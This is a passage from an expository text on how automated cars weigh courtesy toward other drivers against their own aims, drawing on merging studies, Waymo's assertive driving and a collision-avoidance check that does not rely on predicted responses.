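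In the quadratic merge, the choice of baseline changes the car's plan when $\lambda = 3$ but not when $\lambda = 1$. The main-lane driver's cost is zero if the car is absent or fully helpful, so both of those baselines are zero. The carry-on baseline is 0.5 if the car was already pushing at 1. With $\lambda = 3$, the car pushes at 0.73 under the zero baseline and at 1.00 under the carry-on baseline. With $\lambda = 1$, it pushes at 1.14 under either, as it did when the leader gave both drivers' costs equal weight. The baseline is constant while the planner searches, so it affects the plan only by setting the level of the main-lane driver's cost above which the car is penalized.

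None of the baselines is obviously fair. Comparing with an absent car counts the car's presence on the road as an imposition. The carry-on baseline protects whatever the car was already doing, even if that was inconsiderate. A fully helpful baseline can produce strange behaviour. In one of Sun and colleagues' simulations, the automated car reversed to block a third vehicle so that the human could pass undisturbed.

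A car also needs to know more about a driver to be courteous than to predict what the driver will do. The earlier main-lane driver yields like any other but dislikes slow merges. A car that doesn't know this and uses $\lambda = 1$ lowers its push from 1.6 to 1.14 to be considerate, which raises that driver's cost from 1.60 to 2.12.

Sun and colleagues also asked whether people drive courteously. They took 153 lane changes recorded on Interstate 80 in California, learned cost functions from 100 of them, and tested these on the other 53. Trajectories planned with the courtesy term were closer to what the drivers had done than trajectories planned without it, and they left more room for the car behind.

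The test used new lane changes, so the improvement is not just a result of having an extra parameter to fit. But adding the term also lowered the weight on keeping to the speed limit about a hundredfold and raised the weight on smooth acceleration by about as much. Leaving room for the car behind also helps a driver avoid being hit, so the term may capture some self-interest that the other features missed.

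### Who should set the weight

Sun and colleagues say the balance between courtesy and selfishness is hard to set. Learning $\lambda$ from recorded drivers would make the car about as considerate as they were, which may not be what people want from an automated car. They suggest that designers could choose a higher value, particularly when the car has no passengers. Bansal, Cosgun and colleagues (2018), in *Collaborative Planning for Mixed-Autonomy Lane Merging*, suggest adapting $\lambda$ to the passenger, who might want a less considerate car when in a hurry.

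Bansal and colleagues found that an automated car can show some consideration for another driver without making its passenger worse off. On a simulated highway viewed from above, a person and an automated car had to swap lanes before the road ended. The car's planner maximised a weighted sum of both rewards, and the researchers varied the weight $\alpha$ on the car's own reward. They recruited 21 people and kept the results of the 19 with driving licences.

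| Weight $\alpha$ on the car's own reward | Person failed to reach the lane | Car failed to reach the lane |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15.2% | 52.2% |
| 0.6 | 4.3% | 2.1% |
| 1 | 8.3% | 6.7% |

People also merged faster with $\alpha = 0.6$ than with $\alpha = 1$ ($p < 0.05$). The car with $\alpha = 0$ did badly because its reward didn't depend on which lane it was in, so it wandered between lanes.

Bansal and colleagues liken their selfish car ($\alpha = 1$) to Sadigh's nested planner, but the two make different predictions about the person. The selfish car plans both drivers' movements for its own benefit, as if the person were trying to help it, while Sadigh's planner predicts that the person will pursue their own reward. Bansal and colleagues attribute the selfish car's poor results to its false assumption about the person, so the study is at least as much a warning about bad response models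 as about selfishness.

The passenger and the manufacturer both benefit from a low weight, while the driver who has to brake has no say in it, which is a reason for a public authority to set a minimum. Prescribing $\lambda$ would hardly work, because the same value has different effects in different cost functions. Sun and colleagues' fitted weight of 98,900, for example, doesn't show how hard anyone had to brake. A limit on the braking that a car causes, like Burger and colleagues' cap but measured in actual traffic, would apply to any planner. Scarì and colleagues propose that safety assessments also cover the effort and unease that automated cars cause other drivers.

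### Assertive and cautious cars on the road

Waymo, which operates driverless taxis in the United States, has made its cars "confidently assertive". In WUKY's radio interview *Do Waymo self-driving vehicles need way more driving ettiquete?* (2025), the Wall Street Journal reporter Katherine Bindley says that when an early Waymo car and a human driver reached a four-way stop together, the Waymo would always let the human go. Now a Waymo that arrives first is more likely to go first. Waymo says it made the change because cars that are too passive can disrupt traffic.

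People have also seen the cars change lanes without signalling, and police stopped one for an illegal U-turn. Waymo denies that it intends its cars to bend the rules. By its own figures, its cars have 91 percent fewer crashes involving serious injury or worse than human drivers. That figure covers all of Waymo's driving and doesn't isolate the effect of making the cars more assertive. Waymo doesn't mention game theory in its explanation of the change. A company can make a car more assertive with a simple rule or a different weight, so the change is not evidence that Waymo solves nested games.

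A car that always gives way encourages other drivers to go first, for the same reason that the driver in the two-step game held speed when facing a car that could stop. Broaddus and colleagues' trial counts show how large the difference can be. Their third type of car used a neural network trained on how human drivers interact at intersections.

| Automated car | Automated car crossed first | Person crossed first | Share of crossings the car won |
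|---|---|---|---|
| Never yields | 185 | 10 | 95% |
| Imitates human drivers | 84 | 116 | 42% |
| Always yields | 48 | 151 | 24% |

Commitment evidently works on people, at least where a crash hurts nobody. Drivers may have gone simply because they saw the cautious car slow down, so the counts don't show that anyone set out to exploit it. Drivers would have more opportunity to exploit it on a road where people recognise the car model and know how it behaves. Making the car more assertive reduces that opportunity but increases the harm if a driver fails to respond.

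### A check that does not trust the prediction

A separate safety check can limit that harm. The planner proposes a manoeuvre using its response model, and the check allows it only if the car could still avoid a collision without the other driver's help. Liu and colleagues' 10 percent limit on risk and Burger and colleagues' braking cap don't provide this protection, because both rely on the planner's prediction of the response and will be wrong if that prediction is wrong.

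Suppose an automated car starts to change lanes with another car 10 metres behind in the new lane, closing at 5 metres per second. If the other driver holds speed, the gap closes in two seconds. If the automated car needs 1.5 seconds to get back into its own lane, it has half a second to find out whether the driver will brake. Broaddus and colleagues assume a reaction time of half a second, so even a cooperative driver would only just be starting to brake, and the automated car would have to abort the lane change. With a gap of 20 metres, the car has 2.5 seconds before it must turn back, which leaves two seconds after the driver's reaction time to see a response.

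The check makes the car less effective with drivers who do respond. In the quadratic merge, suppose the check caps the danger term at 1.44, calculated as if the driver makes no room. The largest permitted push is then 1.2. The merging car's cost falls from 2.72 to 2.08 with a driver who doesn't react, but rises from 0.80 to 1.00 with a driver who yields as predicted. A cap of 1 would limit the car to the cautious push of a planner that forecasts no response.

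The other driver could also accelerate to close the gap, which is worse than holding speed. If that driver is 10 metres behind and accelerates at 2 metres per second squared, the gap closes in about 1.53 seconds, which leaves the automated car almost no time to decide before it must turn back. A car at the end of its ramp has no lane to return to, so the check must make it stop or find a large enough gap before the ramp runs out.
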